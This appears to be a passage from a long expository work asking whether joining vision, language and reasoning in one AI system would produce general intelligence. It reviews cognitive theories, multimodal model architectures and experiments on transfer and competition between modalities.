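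Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of many specific abilities, somewhat like a stock market index, which summarizes share prices but doesn't cause them. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) argues that their theory supports the idea of general intelligence. The argument has some merit, because in their theory a small group of executive processes limits performance on nearly every test, which explains much of what a general ability was expected to explain. Unlike a general ability, though, these processes can't solve anything alone.

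Human minds use some processes on almost every difficult task, and a builder who copied only the specific abilities would leave those processes out. For the claim that combining vision, language and reasoning produces artificial general intelligence, the existence of these processes matters more than whether they deserve the name "general intelligence".

### What has to connect the parts

In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed another link between the mind's specialists, a small shared space called the global workspace. In his theory, many specialists work at once, outside awareness, and compete to put information into this space. The workspace broadcasts the winning item to all the other specialists, and any that can use it respond. For example, when someone at a noisy party hears their own name, the sound wins the competition. Vision can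 then help locate the speaker, memory can help identify the voice, and language can prepare a reply.

With such a broadcast, a hundred specialists need only a hundred links to a shared workspace, instead of the 4,950 two-way links they would need to communicate directly in pairs. Baars meant global workspace theory to explain consciousness, and most of the research on it concerns which information people are aware of, so the evidence that it explains general intelligence is indirect.

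A workspace is useful only if its contents are in a format that all the parts can interpret. Language is an obvious candidate, but people with aphasia must be using something else. Words also lose detail, such as how far to reach for a cup described as "near the edge of the table."

The parts also need some form of control to decide which information to use and what to do next. The experiments on disoriented adults illustrate this. Explicit instructions were enough to make people use the coloured wall while they repeated speech, so they could evidently already combine colour with shape. Without them, they may not have been attending to the colour. In process overlap theory, control comes from executive processes. For Minsky, it comes from competition among agents, so control doesn't require a separate part with an overview of the whole mind.

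Finally, the parts need shared memory. A workspace holds very little at a time, but if Fodor is right that any belief may bear on any other, the reasoning system needs access to whatever the other parts have learned, including things that didn't seem important at the time. If the vision and language systems keep separate records, the combined machine may recognize a face from yesterday and understand today's email, but fail to link them to the same person.

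## How vision, language and reasoning are joined in one AI system

Engineers can join vision and language more or less tightly. In the loosest designs, separate models exchange sentences. Tighter designs exchange vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words and images inside a network, and the tightest process both with the same weights. The choice matters to the claim that combining these abilities produces general reasoning with nothing essential missing, because later steps cannot use details lost where vision and language connect.

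### Pipelines that exchange text

A pipeline passes the output of one model to the next, often as ordinary text. *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) describes several pipelines built from existing models without further training. In its image captioner, a vision model compares a picture with prepared lists of places, objects, image types and numbers of people, and picks the closest matches. A program inserts those words into a template, and the language model GPT-3 continues the text with 20 possible captions. The vision model then ranks the captions by how well they match the picture, and the system returns the best one.

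GPT-3 never receives the picture itself. Zeng, Attarian and colleagues found that their system often missed the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or the position of one object relative to another. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while a 50-word description has around 300 characters. Much of the image is redundant, but whether the man by the door looked annoyed, for example, depends on a detail the lists left out.

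In another of their tests, the system captioned images from articles. When it had the article and a list of detected objects, it scored 38.9 on a standard measure of agreement with human captions. It scored 93.8 when it also had an accurate description of the image. This suggests that the description matters a lot, though the gap may exaggerate how much is lost without it, since a good description and a good caption of the same picture probably share many words.

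Text makes a convenient shared memory. The same researchers turned first-person video into a written log of events, so that a language model could answer questions such as "why did I go to the front porch today?" by reading the log. But the program writes the log before anyone asks a question, so it may leave out details needed for the answer.

Today's agents can reduce this problem by going back to the image. With the right harness, a language model can call a vision model again with a more specific question or a cropped part of the picture. But it still has to detect that a detail may be missing, which is hard for the reasons Fodor gave.

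Pipelines are also hard to train as a whole. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a main model that divides a task among helper models working in parallel. Training changes the main model but leaves the helpers' weights fixed. A helper can fail even when the final answer is right, or succeed when it is wrong, so it is difficult to know which helper to correct.

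A pipeline is the most literal way to combine vision, language and reasoning, but like the chess program joined to a language model, it can fail even if every part is excellent.

### Late fusion, which exchanges vectors

Late fusion replaces the written description with vectors. According to Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, most multimodal language models follow this plan. They have a vision encoder, which is a network already trained on images, a language model already trained on text, and a small connector between them. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the process could go like this:

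1. A program cuts the photograph into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives 16 rows of 16 squares, or 256 patches, each containing 588 numbers for its red, green and blue values.
2. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the surrounding patches. A patch of brown fur can therefore get a different vector on a dog than on a coat.
3. The connector converts each vector to the length that the language model uses.
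4. The language model processes the 256 image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence, and writes an answer.

The last step works because a language model converts each piece of text, or token, into a vector before processing it. An image vector takes the place of a token's vector, although it needn't correspond to any word.

The connector can be very simple. LLaVA, the model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses a single matrix W to turn the encoder's vectors Z into vectors H for the language model:

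H = W × Z

If each vector in Z has 1,024 numbers and each one in H has 4,096, W contains about 4.2 million weights, while a language model can have several billion. LLaVA's developers first trained only W, on images with captions. They then trained W and the language model together on conversations about images. They left the encoder unchanged in both stages.

Image vectors can carry more information than a caption because the language model selects from them as it writes its answer. It selects through attention, a calculation that determines how much each position in the sequence draws on the others. An answer about a shirt can draw heavily on the image patches that show it, without anyone having to decide beforehand that the shirt matters.

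If the encoder discarded a detail, the language model can't recover it from the vectors. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also criticizes late fusion for forcing rich visual signals into a space that the language model developed for text.

The language model may not use the image immediately. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) reports an experiment that took answers from intermediate layers of the model Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy on questions about images was almost zero before layer 18 and then rose noticeably. The paper concludes that the earlier layers hadn't yet combined the image with the question, but they may have held some of the right information in a form that the output stage couldn't read.

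Late fusion is more promising than a pipeline for the claim that combining vision, language and reasoning produces artificial general intelligence. It joins parts that start out separate and preserves much of what each has learned, but it can't supply information that neither part learned to represent.

### Native multimodal training, which shares weights

In native multimodal training, one network learns from text and images together from the start. A web page becomes a single sequence, with the vectors for each photograph placed among the surrounding words. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such networks without an existing vision encoder in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. A single layer turns each image patch into a vector, and the rest of the network learns how to use it.

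Developers also have to choose what the network should predict. The simplest choice is the next piece of text, called a token. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes this approach, in which training measures errors only on text tokens. Images then affect the weights only by helping to predict text, so training puts little direct pressure on the network to learn visual details that people rarely write about.

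Another option is to train the network to predict images too. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, represents each image as a series of codes from a fixed vocabulary. According to *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026), this puts text and images into one stream, and the network can learn from both by predicting the next token.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, use two training objectives in one network. It predicts the next token for text, and for images it learns to remove random noise by a method called flow matching. If z₀ is a number in the clean image's representation, ε is random noise and t is between 0 and 1, the network receives the mixture

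zₜ = (1 − t) × ε + t × z₀

and has to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the clean value. Suppose the clean value is 0.8, the noise is −0.2 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.05 and the correct prediction is 1.0. Moving the remaining three-quarters of the way in that direction adds 0.75 and gives 0.8 again. To create a new image, the network starts from pure noise and repeats the process in 25 small steps. During training, the image error counts three times as much as the text error:

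total error = text error + 3 × image error

Even here, text and images don't share all the weights. Tong and colleagues' standard network has 2.3 billion weights but uses only 1.5 billion for any one token, because text and images go through separate layers after each attention step. About 0.8 billion weights are therefore used only for text, about 0.8 billion only for images, and at most 0.7 billion for both. This arrangement worked better than sharing all the layers. By default, the system also has a vision encoder with fixed weights in front of the network.

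### How current models are built

The companies that make the highest-scoring models usually keep their design details secret, so most of the public evidence comes from models that anyone can download. Developers often call these models "native", but they use the word for quite different designs.

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Google models as natively multimodal, although most have vision encoders whose weights stay fixed during the main training. In the largest model, the encoder makes up less than 2% of the weights. The 12-billion-weight version has no encoder and uses a single projection to convert each image patch into a vector. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as natively trained on text, images and video, but Qwen3.5 also has a vision encoder.

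| Model | What processes the image first | How the model learned from text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Existing encoder, then a projector | A text-only model, followed by joint training on about 15 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3.5 | Vision encoder | Joint training on text, images and video |
| Gemma 4 31B | Encoder with fixed weights | Joint training of the rest of the network |
| Gemma 4 12B | One projection | Joint training from scratch, with audio as well |
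| Inkling-Small | Small four-layer network | Training on text, images, audio and video |

Kimi K2.5 shows how blurred the categories are. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* classifies it as early fusion, another name for native training. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the Kimi team as an example of late fusion. Both descriptions are partly right, because the joint training was as long as the text-only training that preceded it. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) calls LLaVA "early fusion", though most other researchers would call it late fusion.

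*Kimi K3* (2026) describes Moonshot's later model, which has 2.8 trillion weights and "native vision capabilities". It uses a mixture-of-experts design, which divides some layers into 896 small networks and activates 16 of them for each token. Training determines what each of these "experts" does; no engineer assigns one to vision and another to logic. Tong and colleagues found that some specialization by modality developed in their own mixture-of-experts networks without being designed.

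A model without separate encoders can still process speech largely on its own in its early layers and combine it with other inputs later. Harwath and colleagues gave two such models, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, 1,000 recordings of speech each and varied the text and pictures that came with them. In the first 12 of Gemma's 48 layers, the representation of the speech hardly changed when the text and pictures did. In later layers, it depended increasingly on them.

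They then processed the text, image and sound of 1,142 questions separately in the early layers and combined them only in the later layers. The models did just as well as when all three were processed together from the start, even though the questions were designed to require both the image and the sound. The early layers had apparently learned to work much like separate encoders.

This arrangement closely resembles Fodor's picture of the mind, in which encapsulated senses feed a more general system. It supports the premise that abilities are separable, at least for the early stages of perception, but gives no comparable support for separating language from reasoning, because both depend on the later layers.

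Native training, in which one network learns vision and language together, fits the premise about joining parts less well. If such a network turns out to reason generally, that shows one network can acquire all of these abilities, but not that engineers could have got the same result by building them separately and joining them.

### Where the reasoning comes from

In every model in the table, the network that handles language also does the reasoning, usually by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Gemma 4's "thinking mode" works this way, and its developers added it in the later stages of training.

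Writing out intermediate steps helps a model reason because the network does a limited amount of calculation for each token. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. Each intermediate result becomes part of the input for the next step. The model therefore does more calculation with the same weights, and the text serves as its working memory.

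A model learns some of this from worked solutions in its original training data, and developers often train it on more of them. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to how well the model's own attempts turn out. For a mathematics problem, the model might write eight solutions, and a program scores each one 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. If three are correct, the average score is 0.375. A common method subtracts this average from each score, which gives each correct solution a value of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to use steps that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or trying another approach.

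The same method works for questions about images. Kimi K2.5's developers first trained the model on text-only examples of reasoning and using tools. This was enough for it to start analysing pictures by writing programs to measure or count objects, but it sometimes ignored the picture. The developers then used reinforcement learning on counting, chart and science problems that couldn't be solved without looking at the image. They grouped the training tasks by ability, such as reasoning or coding, and mixed text and image questions within each group.

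A typical current system has a vision encoder and a larger network that does everything else, and Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder. "Combining three modules" is therefore a poor description of most current systems. Part of the larger network may still specialize in reasoning, but engineers didn't build that part separately and can't simply attach it to another model.

Developers add reasoning by further training a network that already handles language. How well this works depends on the problems they choose and how reliably they can score the answers. A program can check a sum instantly, but it can't easily score advice to a grieving friend. This dependence on scoring is a reason to reexamine the premise that a system combining vision, language and reasoning is missing nothing essential.

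### Adding action

An AI system can process actions in the same sequence as words and images. Gato, the DeepMind network that set off the 2022 argument about scale, is the clearest early example. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted everything Gato received or produced into tokens. They represented pieces of text as numbers from 0 to 31,999 and button presses as numbers from 0 to 1,023. For continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint, they divided the range into 1,024 steps, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. They split images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

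To control a robot, Gato takes in the tokens for the camera images and joint positions and predicts the tokens for the next action. A program converts the predicted tokens into movement commands, the robot moves, and new observations join the sequence. The network uses the same 1.2 billion weights for every task.

Gato learned by imitation. About 85% of its training examples came from control tasks, mostly recordings of specialist programs, each trained on a particular task by reinforcement learning. It reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, but the specialists it copied were still better at Atari games. Its memory was also very short because the input held only 1,024 tokens. Two full-size images from the robot's cameras would have taken up 128 of them, so the input would have had room for fewer than eight moments, or less than half a second of movement.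 Reed and colleagues extended the model's memory with an extra mechanism when they ran it.

A network can contain many skills without using them together, even when they share the same weights. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato didn't fully benefit from having a single framework for all its tasks. This is a problem for the claim that combining vision, language and reasoning produces artificial general intelligence, since sharing weights is the tightest way to combine them.

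Later developers mostly started from models that already combined vision and language. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes adapting such a model to control robots, play games and operate software. The developers first trained it on demonstrations, but the agent rarely recovered well from its own mistakes, probably because successful demonstrations contain few mistakes. They then added reinforcement learning, which exposes an agent to the results of its errors.

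Models that turn images and instructions into robot movements are now called vision-language-action models. Some are quite modular. *ProgVLA* (2026) describes one with separate encoders for camera images, written instructions and the positions of the robot's joints. A shared network combines the encoders' vectors and condenses them into a few for a controller to use. The parts exchange vectors, as in late fusion, so the controller depends on the information that the condensed vectors preserve.

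Companies also still divide abilities among models. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed separate models for controlling robots and for generating video and music, alongside its general Gemini models. Hassabis hoped that a single model would bring such projects together, but no such model had yet replaced them.

### LeCun's modular alternative

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a much more modular design. Its perception module estimates the current state of the world, and its actor module proposes a series of actions. A world model predicts the result of each action, and a cost module scores the predicted results, giving better ones lower scores. The actor revises its plan to reduce the total cost, carries out the first action and starts again. A short-term memory stores the states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules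 to the task.

In this design, reasoning is a search through predicted outcomes. Suppose a robot's hand is 10 centimetres to the left of a cup and the actor can move it 5, 10 or 15 centimetres to the right. The world model predicts that the hand will end up 5, 0 or 5 centimetres from the cup, so the middle option has the lowest cost. With three options at each of ten steps, there would be 59,049 possible plans. LeCun wanted the modules to exchange vectors in a way that lets the actor calculate how to improve a plan instead of trying every one.

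This design is the closest thing to a blueprint for building intelligence from parts, but the parts aren't vision, language and reasoning. It has no language module, and reasoning comes from several modules interacting. The design also requires a cost module to give the system a goal, and goals aren't part of the claim that combining the three abilities produces general intelligence.

Meta built part of the design in V-JEPA 2, released in 2025. It has an encoder for perception and a world model that predicts vectors instead of pixels. To direct a robot arm, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, and a search procedure looks for actions with a low cost, which is the distance between their predicted outcome and the picture. V-JEPA 2 has no configurator, and it doesn't choose its own goals.

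LeCun is also a senior author on *Beyond Language Modeling*, whose results make a separate world model look less necessary. In it, Tong and colleagues gave their network a camera view and an action written as text, and trained it to predict the next view. The network learned to do this mostly from general training on material such as video, and relatively little from examples of navigation. It learned to predict the effects of actions alongside language and vision, without a separate module.

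## What a model gains and loses when vision is added to language

Besides learning to describe pictures, a model trained on both pictures and text might get better at tasks written entirely in words. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Training on pictures can also make a model worse at language, because a network has a limited number of weights, and the ones it uses for pictures may no longer be available for language.

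The premise that vision, language and reasoning together lack nothing essential to general intelligence requires that a system can use them jointly, so that it can draw one conclusion from a fact in a picture and a fact in a sentence. The premise doesn't strictly require transfer, but transfer would be a reason to expect more from the combination than from the abilities separately.

### Real pictures and blank ones

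Comparing a language model with a multimodal model doesn't isolate the effect of pictures, since the multimodal model has usually also read millions of captions. *More Than Seeing* reports an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers trained six pairs of models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and 75 billion tokens from documents with images. One model in each pair received the real images. For the other, the researchers replaced every image patch with the same blank vector and left the captions, the order of the data and all the settings unchanged. Both models predicted only text. The models ranged from 71 million to 3 billion active weights, the weights a network uses for any one token.

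The researchers measured the benefit of pictures as

gap = (error with blanks − error with pictures) ÷ error with pictures

On ordinary text, the gap averaged −0.006% and never exceeded about 0.13% in either direction, so training on pictures made the models neither better nor worse at predicting text. Average scores on 15 tests of knowledge, mathematics, logic and coding were also close. The models trained on pictures did somewhat better at coding and commonsense questions, but not by enough to change the overall result.

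Pictures helped more with text that came with images as training grew. The benefit rose from 3.35% at the smallest computing budget to 8.09% at the largest, which was about 24 times the smallest. In the fitted trend, each doubling of compute makes the benefit about 19% larger. Some benefit was inevitable, because a photograph of a beagle makes the word "beagle" easier to predict, but the growth suggests that models trained with more compute get more out of the same kind of picture. Because this benefit was measured on material with pictures, it isn't evidence of transfer.

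To look for transfer, the researchers gave the models 15 tests of spatial reasoning written entirely in words. The largest model trained on pictures scored 44.3%, and its partner trained without them scored 39.9%. The advantage was 3.6 points for the models with 128 million active weights, about 1.2 points for two larger sizes, and absent at one of the six sizes. Averaged over the training of the largest models, pictures added 2.9 points in locating objects, 3.0 in navigation and 5.2 in symbolic planning, but the difference was within 0.6 points of zero in geometry, spatial relations and physical common sense.

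The planning tests included Blocksworld, in which a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. A single illegal move makes the answer wrong. The largest model trained on pictures solved 27.6% of the problems, compared with 21.0% for its partner trained on blanks. On the tallest towers, with 5 to 12 blocks, it solved 64 of 385 problems and its partner solved 50, a difference small enough to be partly luck. The model trained on blanks more often stopped too early, with a legal plan that missed the goal. The model trained on pictures made about twice as many moves that the rules didn't allow at that point, often trying to pick up a block with another on top of it, so it may have been better at representing the finished tower but no better at following the rules for building it.

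These results suggest that pictures help a model keep track of where things are, even when the problem is in words. But increasing the model's size from 71 million to 3 billion active weights, without any pictures, raised the spatial score by about 25 points, several times the gain from pictures in the largest model. Pictures made almost no difference to the average score on the general language tests, so the results give little support to the idea that vision makes a language model more intelligent in general.

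### The cost of learning from images

A model trained on both images and text needs more computing power to predict text as well as a text-only model. Wu and colleagues estimated how much more by training models with 10, 20 or 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens. These models needed about 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more compute, respectively.

To illustrate the last of these figures, suppose the text-only model uses 100 units of compute. The multimodal model then needs about 117, with 90 for text and 27 for multimodal data. If the multimodal data had not helped with language, the model would have needed 100 units for text and 30 for multimodal data. It needed only 90 for text, so it must have learned some language from the multimodal data.

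The saving probably comes from the text in the captions and surrounding paragraphs rather than from the images. In *More Than Seeing*, which used the same proportion of multimodal data, blank images led to the same text error as real ones. The figures are estimates from curves fitted to the training runs, and reaching the best point on a curve can require a different model size, so they are not exact instructions for training a model. Still, an extra 17% is modest for a model that can process images and is no worse at language.

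### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes a broader set of experiments, led by researchers at Meta, testing which abilities help a model learn others. The standard network had 1.5 billion active weights, between the two largest sizes above, and it learned both to understand and to produce images. In each experiment, the researchers fixed the training for one ability at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens for another.

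| Training added | Effect on language | Effect on questions about images | Effect on producing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | not applicable | better | better |
| Images to describe | slightly worse | not applicable | better |
| Images to produce | little change | little change | not applicable |

Training on text improved the network's answers to every category of question about images, especially those that required outside knowledge or reading a chart. This is partly because the questions and answers are in words. Training on text also reduced the network's error in producing images without a written prompt, which is harder to explain. Training the network to describe images lowered its language scores a little, which the researchers attribute mostly to the difference in style between captions and ordinary text.

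They also ran a more controlled test with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from the training examples for drawing images but kept it in those for describing them, or the reverse. Colours and shapes didn't transfer in either direction. A network that could correctly answer questions about yellow objects couldn't draw them unless its drawing examples included yellow. Size, number and spatial relations did transfer from describing to drawing, but hardly at all from drawing to describing.

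Some of the failures were partial. When the researchers later added the missing colour or shape to the questions, networks that had already drawn it learned to answer much faster than networks that had never encountered it, and their average accuracy during this period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. The drawing practice had evidently left something useful in the weights that the networks couldn't use at first. Definitions of AGI based on learning would count this kind of transfer, but a test of finished skills would not detect it.

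Tong and colleagues found another sign that variety helps. They trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixed versions answered questions about images better, despite a fifth as much training on that task. Since three different kinds of material all helped, the benefit probably comes as much from variety as from anything specific to text.

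### When the two compete

The small loss in language ability could have two causes. Pictures might take up weights that would otherwise be used for language, or the text that comes with pictures might be a poor substitute for ordinary writing. Tong and colleagues separated these causes by adding video without any words. Compared with a text-only network, a network trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of other material predicted web text slightly better when the other material was silent video, and slightly worse when it was captioned images. The captions that differed most from ordinary web text did the most harm. In *More Than Seeing*, removing the pictures and keeping the captions made almost no difference, which fits the second explanation.

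The Meta-led experiments gave partly opposite results. Networks that learned to produce natural photographs predicted text slightly worse than a text-only network, even though most of the photographs came without captions. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Photographs raised it by 0.075 and video by 0.052. These changes are tiny, because networks of the same size in the study had perplexities of about 16 to 19 even after ten times as much training. The two teams also used different amounts of training, so their disagreement over video may not mean much.

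Training on pictures of a single solid colour lowered perplexity by 0.211, a bigger effect than the harm from photographs. A plain blue square contains no knowledge about the world that could help with language, so the improvement must have come from some effect on the training process, which the researchers don't identify. In any experiment on transfer, then, a model can get better at language after training on images without having learned anything from what they show.

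The network's design also affects whether the two kinds of data help or harm each other. When text and plain images went through the same weights, perplexity was 0.272 worse than with text alone. The best of these designs, which produced the 0.211 improvement, gave each modality its own feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time, but shared the attention layers, where tokens exchange information. Separating the attention layers too removed most of the improvement, and separating everything left a network that performed like one trained on text alone.

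Tong and colleagues conclude that competition between modalities is "largely solvable", and their results mostly support this. At their largest budget, a network trained on vision and language had a slightly better perplexity on web text than a text-only one, 13.3 compared with 13.6. In a mixture-of-experts design, the multimodal network did slightly worse, at 12.3 compared with 12.0. They also found a small loss on text unlike the training data.

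As networks grow, the amount of data they need for vision rises faster than the amount they need for language. In ordinary networks, Tong and colleagues estimate that the ideal ratio of visual to text data would be 14 times as high at 100 billion weights as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. Developers who keep the ratio fixed would therefore give the largest models too little visual data. The mixture-of-experts design used for many current models reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it.

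### Joining early or late

Late fusion, in which engineers attach a trained vision network to a trained language model, comes closest to combining finished parts, but the evidence for it is the least favourable. The Meta-led researchers trained several networks on 1 trillion tokens each but introduced images at different times. Some networks were trained on text and images together throughout, while others were trained on up to 800 billion tokens of text first. Networks that received images later did worse on most visual tasks. The extra text improved language performance only slightly, and the improvement had almost levelled off by 600 billion tokens.

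That comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because starting later also meant much less training on images. A network given images from the start trained on about 500 billion visual tokens, while one given images only after 800 billion tokens trained on 100 billion.

Another of their experiments removed this difference. They gave networks between zero and 800 billion tokens of text-only training, then trained each one on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. The layers reserved for images always started from random weights. After longer text-only training, those layers produced weaker signals, and the network gave less attention to the image while writing about it. The researchers call this "vision laziness". A network that is already good at guessing from words can reduce its error that way, so it has less need to use the image.

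Weak signals and low attention are indirect measures, since a network could in principle extract enough information from an image while giving it little attention. But the finding fits what happened with Kimi K2.5, which also started as a text-only model and sometimes ignored images until its developers trained it on problems that it couldn't solve without them. That example also suggests that training can correct the problem.

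Researchers trained networks on language, image understanding and image production one after another, in all six possible orders. On visual tasks, none of these networks did as well as one that learned all three together, even when vision came before language, as it does in children. Repeating some earlier material in each stage, to reduce forgetting, helped only slightly.

This means that joining the parts takes much of the work, which is a difficulty for the idea of building each one to a human level and then joining them. Joined parts could still be enough, because engineers can continue training after they join them.

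### From written reasoning to visual reasoning

Reasoning seems to transfer between modalities more easily than perception does. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve reasoning in Korean by training nine models, with 4 billion to 35 billion weights, on about 260,000 worked solutions that switched between English and Korean. They also report gains on multimodal tasks, although the training data contained no images.

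The project didn't aim to develop multimodal ability, so this is supporting evidence rather than a controlled test of transfer. It is consistent with what Kimi K2.5's developers found, which was that they needed only text examples to get the model to start analysing pictures.

In current models, training on written reasoning probably also improves reasoning about images, because the same network does both. A habit such as checking an intermediate result can therefore help with a chart as well as an equation. But this training shouldn't help a model see a detail it had missed, because it can only improve what the model does with the details it has.

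### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

One explanation for transfer is that text and images are records of the same world. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph and a sentence are two shadows of one object, and a network that models either one well enough should come to represent something like the object itself.

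Researchers can measure how similarly a vision network and a language model represent the same things without training them together. They take a thousand captioned photographs and, for each one, find which other photographs the vision network represents most similarly to it and which other captions the language model represents most similarly to its caption. If a beagle's photograph has a labrador and a poodle among its nearest neighbours, and the beagle's caption has the captions of the same two dogs, those neighbours overlap. Averaging the overlap over all the photographs gives a score between 0 and 1. Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher when compared with vision networks, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, and they left open whether that should count as strong similarity.

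If the hypothesis is right, it would explain why text helps a network with images, as the Meta-led researchers suggest. A network trained on text about dogs, streets and kitchens would already have much of the structure it needs to interpret pictures of them. The hypothesis would also explain why pictures added so little to general language ability in *More Than Seeing*, since a model trained on enough text might already have learned most of what the pictures could add.

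Other results from the same Meta-led study are difficult to fit into this account. The text that helped most with producing images was artificial, with each "word" made of a single letter repeated a few times. Such text doesn't describe any world, so it did not give the network a shared picture of reality. Knowledge of colours and shapes also failed to transfer between describing and drawing, even within a single network that was learning about the same scenes. If separate networks converge on the same representation, it is surprising that one network had to learn a colour such as yellow separately for each task.

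Tong and colleagues use Plato's cave to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe text as a "lossy compression of reality", and say that language models have mastered descriptions of the shadows but miss much of the physics, geometry and causality behind them. On their view, no amount of text would replace visual data. The modest spatial gains in *More Than Seeing* give this some support, because pictures helped in the very areas where written descriptions tend to lack detail.

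The two positions may be compatible, because text and images could lead to similar knowledge of which things are alike, such as beagles and labradors, while each also carries information that the other lacks. Similar representations wouldn't guarantee good reasoning, though. A model could represent dogs similarly from images and from text and still fail to combine what a picture shows with what a passage says.

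### Recognizing and reasoning at the same time

Some models have each ability but fail to use them together, which is the most direct evidence against the premise that joined abilities lack nothing essential. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave simple logic puzzles to four openly available models that accept text, images and sound. In a typical puzzle, the rule is that anyone who is friendly, purple and red is also clean, and the model is given the facts that Erin is friendly, Erin is purple and Erin is red. Each fact could appear as a sentence, a spoken recording or a small labelled diagram. The model then chose from four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

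The table shows how often the models answered correctly when all three facts came in the same form and when each came in a different form.

| Model | All in text | All in sound | All in images | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni | 87.7% | 59.4% | 50.5% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8% | 98.8% | 87.5% | 49.9% |
| MiniCPM-o | 92.4% | 89.3% | 74.8% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 99.6% | 82.2% | 80.0% | 79.1% |
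| Average | 94.6% | 82.4% | 73.2% | 52.0% |

Every model did worse when one of a puzzle's three facts was in an image than when all three were. Difficulty reading images can't explain this result, shown in the last column, because it would make the puzzles with more facts in images harder. For Phi-4, however, the difference was less than one percentage point, so combining modalities doesn't inevitably cause this failure.

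Adding modalities raised accuracy to 98.7% when each one contained a separate fact that was enough to solve the puzzle, since a model that missed one fact could use another. When only one modality held the useful fact and the others held irrelevant ones, accuracy fell to 70.3%, compared with 94.5% when everything was in text. When the modalities supported different answers, some models relied on a modality they used poorly. Baichuan chose the answer from the image 49% of the time, although it reasoned least accurately from images.

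Wang and colleagues tested the abilities separately. The models could identify the facts in every form almost perfectly, and they could reason well once the facts were in text. Accuracy fell when they had to do both in one step. Asking the model to list all the facts first and then reason about the list restored much of the lost accuracy. So did adjusting the first four layers of the language network to spread their attention more evenly.

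The remedy is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build general intelligence from these abilities, because it required no new knowledge and, in the case of the instructions, no change to the model. But it also shows that the model could not reason reliably until it had turned everything into text, as a pipeline does. That did no harm in these puzzles, but a written description of a real scene would leave details out.

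Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, found a related failure in detecting contradictions between text and images. They asked models questions about two conflicting pieces of evidence, such as a photograph of a red bus and a description of the same bus as blue. Models detected the conflict about 90% of the time when both pieces were text or both were images. When one was text and the other an image, the rate fell as low as 3%. Telling the models to report conflicts raised the rates overall, but a gap remained between mixed pairs and pairs of the same type.

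The same problem occurred with two languages, so it is not specific to vision. Models that noticed contradictions between two English reports, or between two Chinese ones, often missed them between an English report and a Chinese one. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan traced the problem to the models' attention, which went mostly to English rather than Chinese, and to text rather than images. Artificially increasing attention to the neglected source improved detection by up to 43 percentage points for languages and 18 for images.

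More training on each modality separately didn't correct the imbalance, because a model only has to divide its attention between text and images when they appear together. Combining tasks from different modalities in the same training example reduced the imbalance and raised scores on several tests of vision and language. This suggests that a model needs training in combining its abilities as well as in each one separately.

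### What carries over to the leading models

The models in these experiments were small or are now old. The largest model in *More Than Seeing* was trained on 325 billion tokens, while Kimi K2.5's joint training alone used about 15 trillion. *Compose and Fuse* tested its puzzles on models with between 5.6 billion and 8 billion weights, and the study of contradictions used GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian. Controlled experiments have to be small because few organizations could afford to train a leading model twice, once with images and once without. Small experiments can show that an effect exists and what causes it, but not how large it is in a system hundreds of times bigger.

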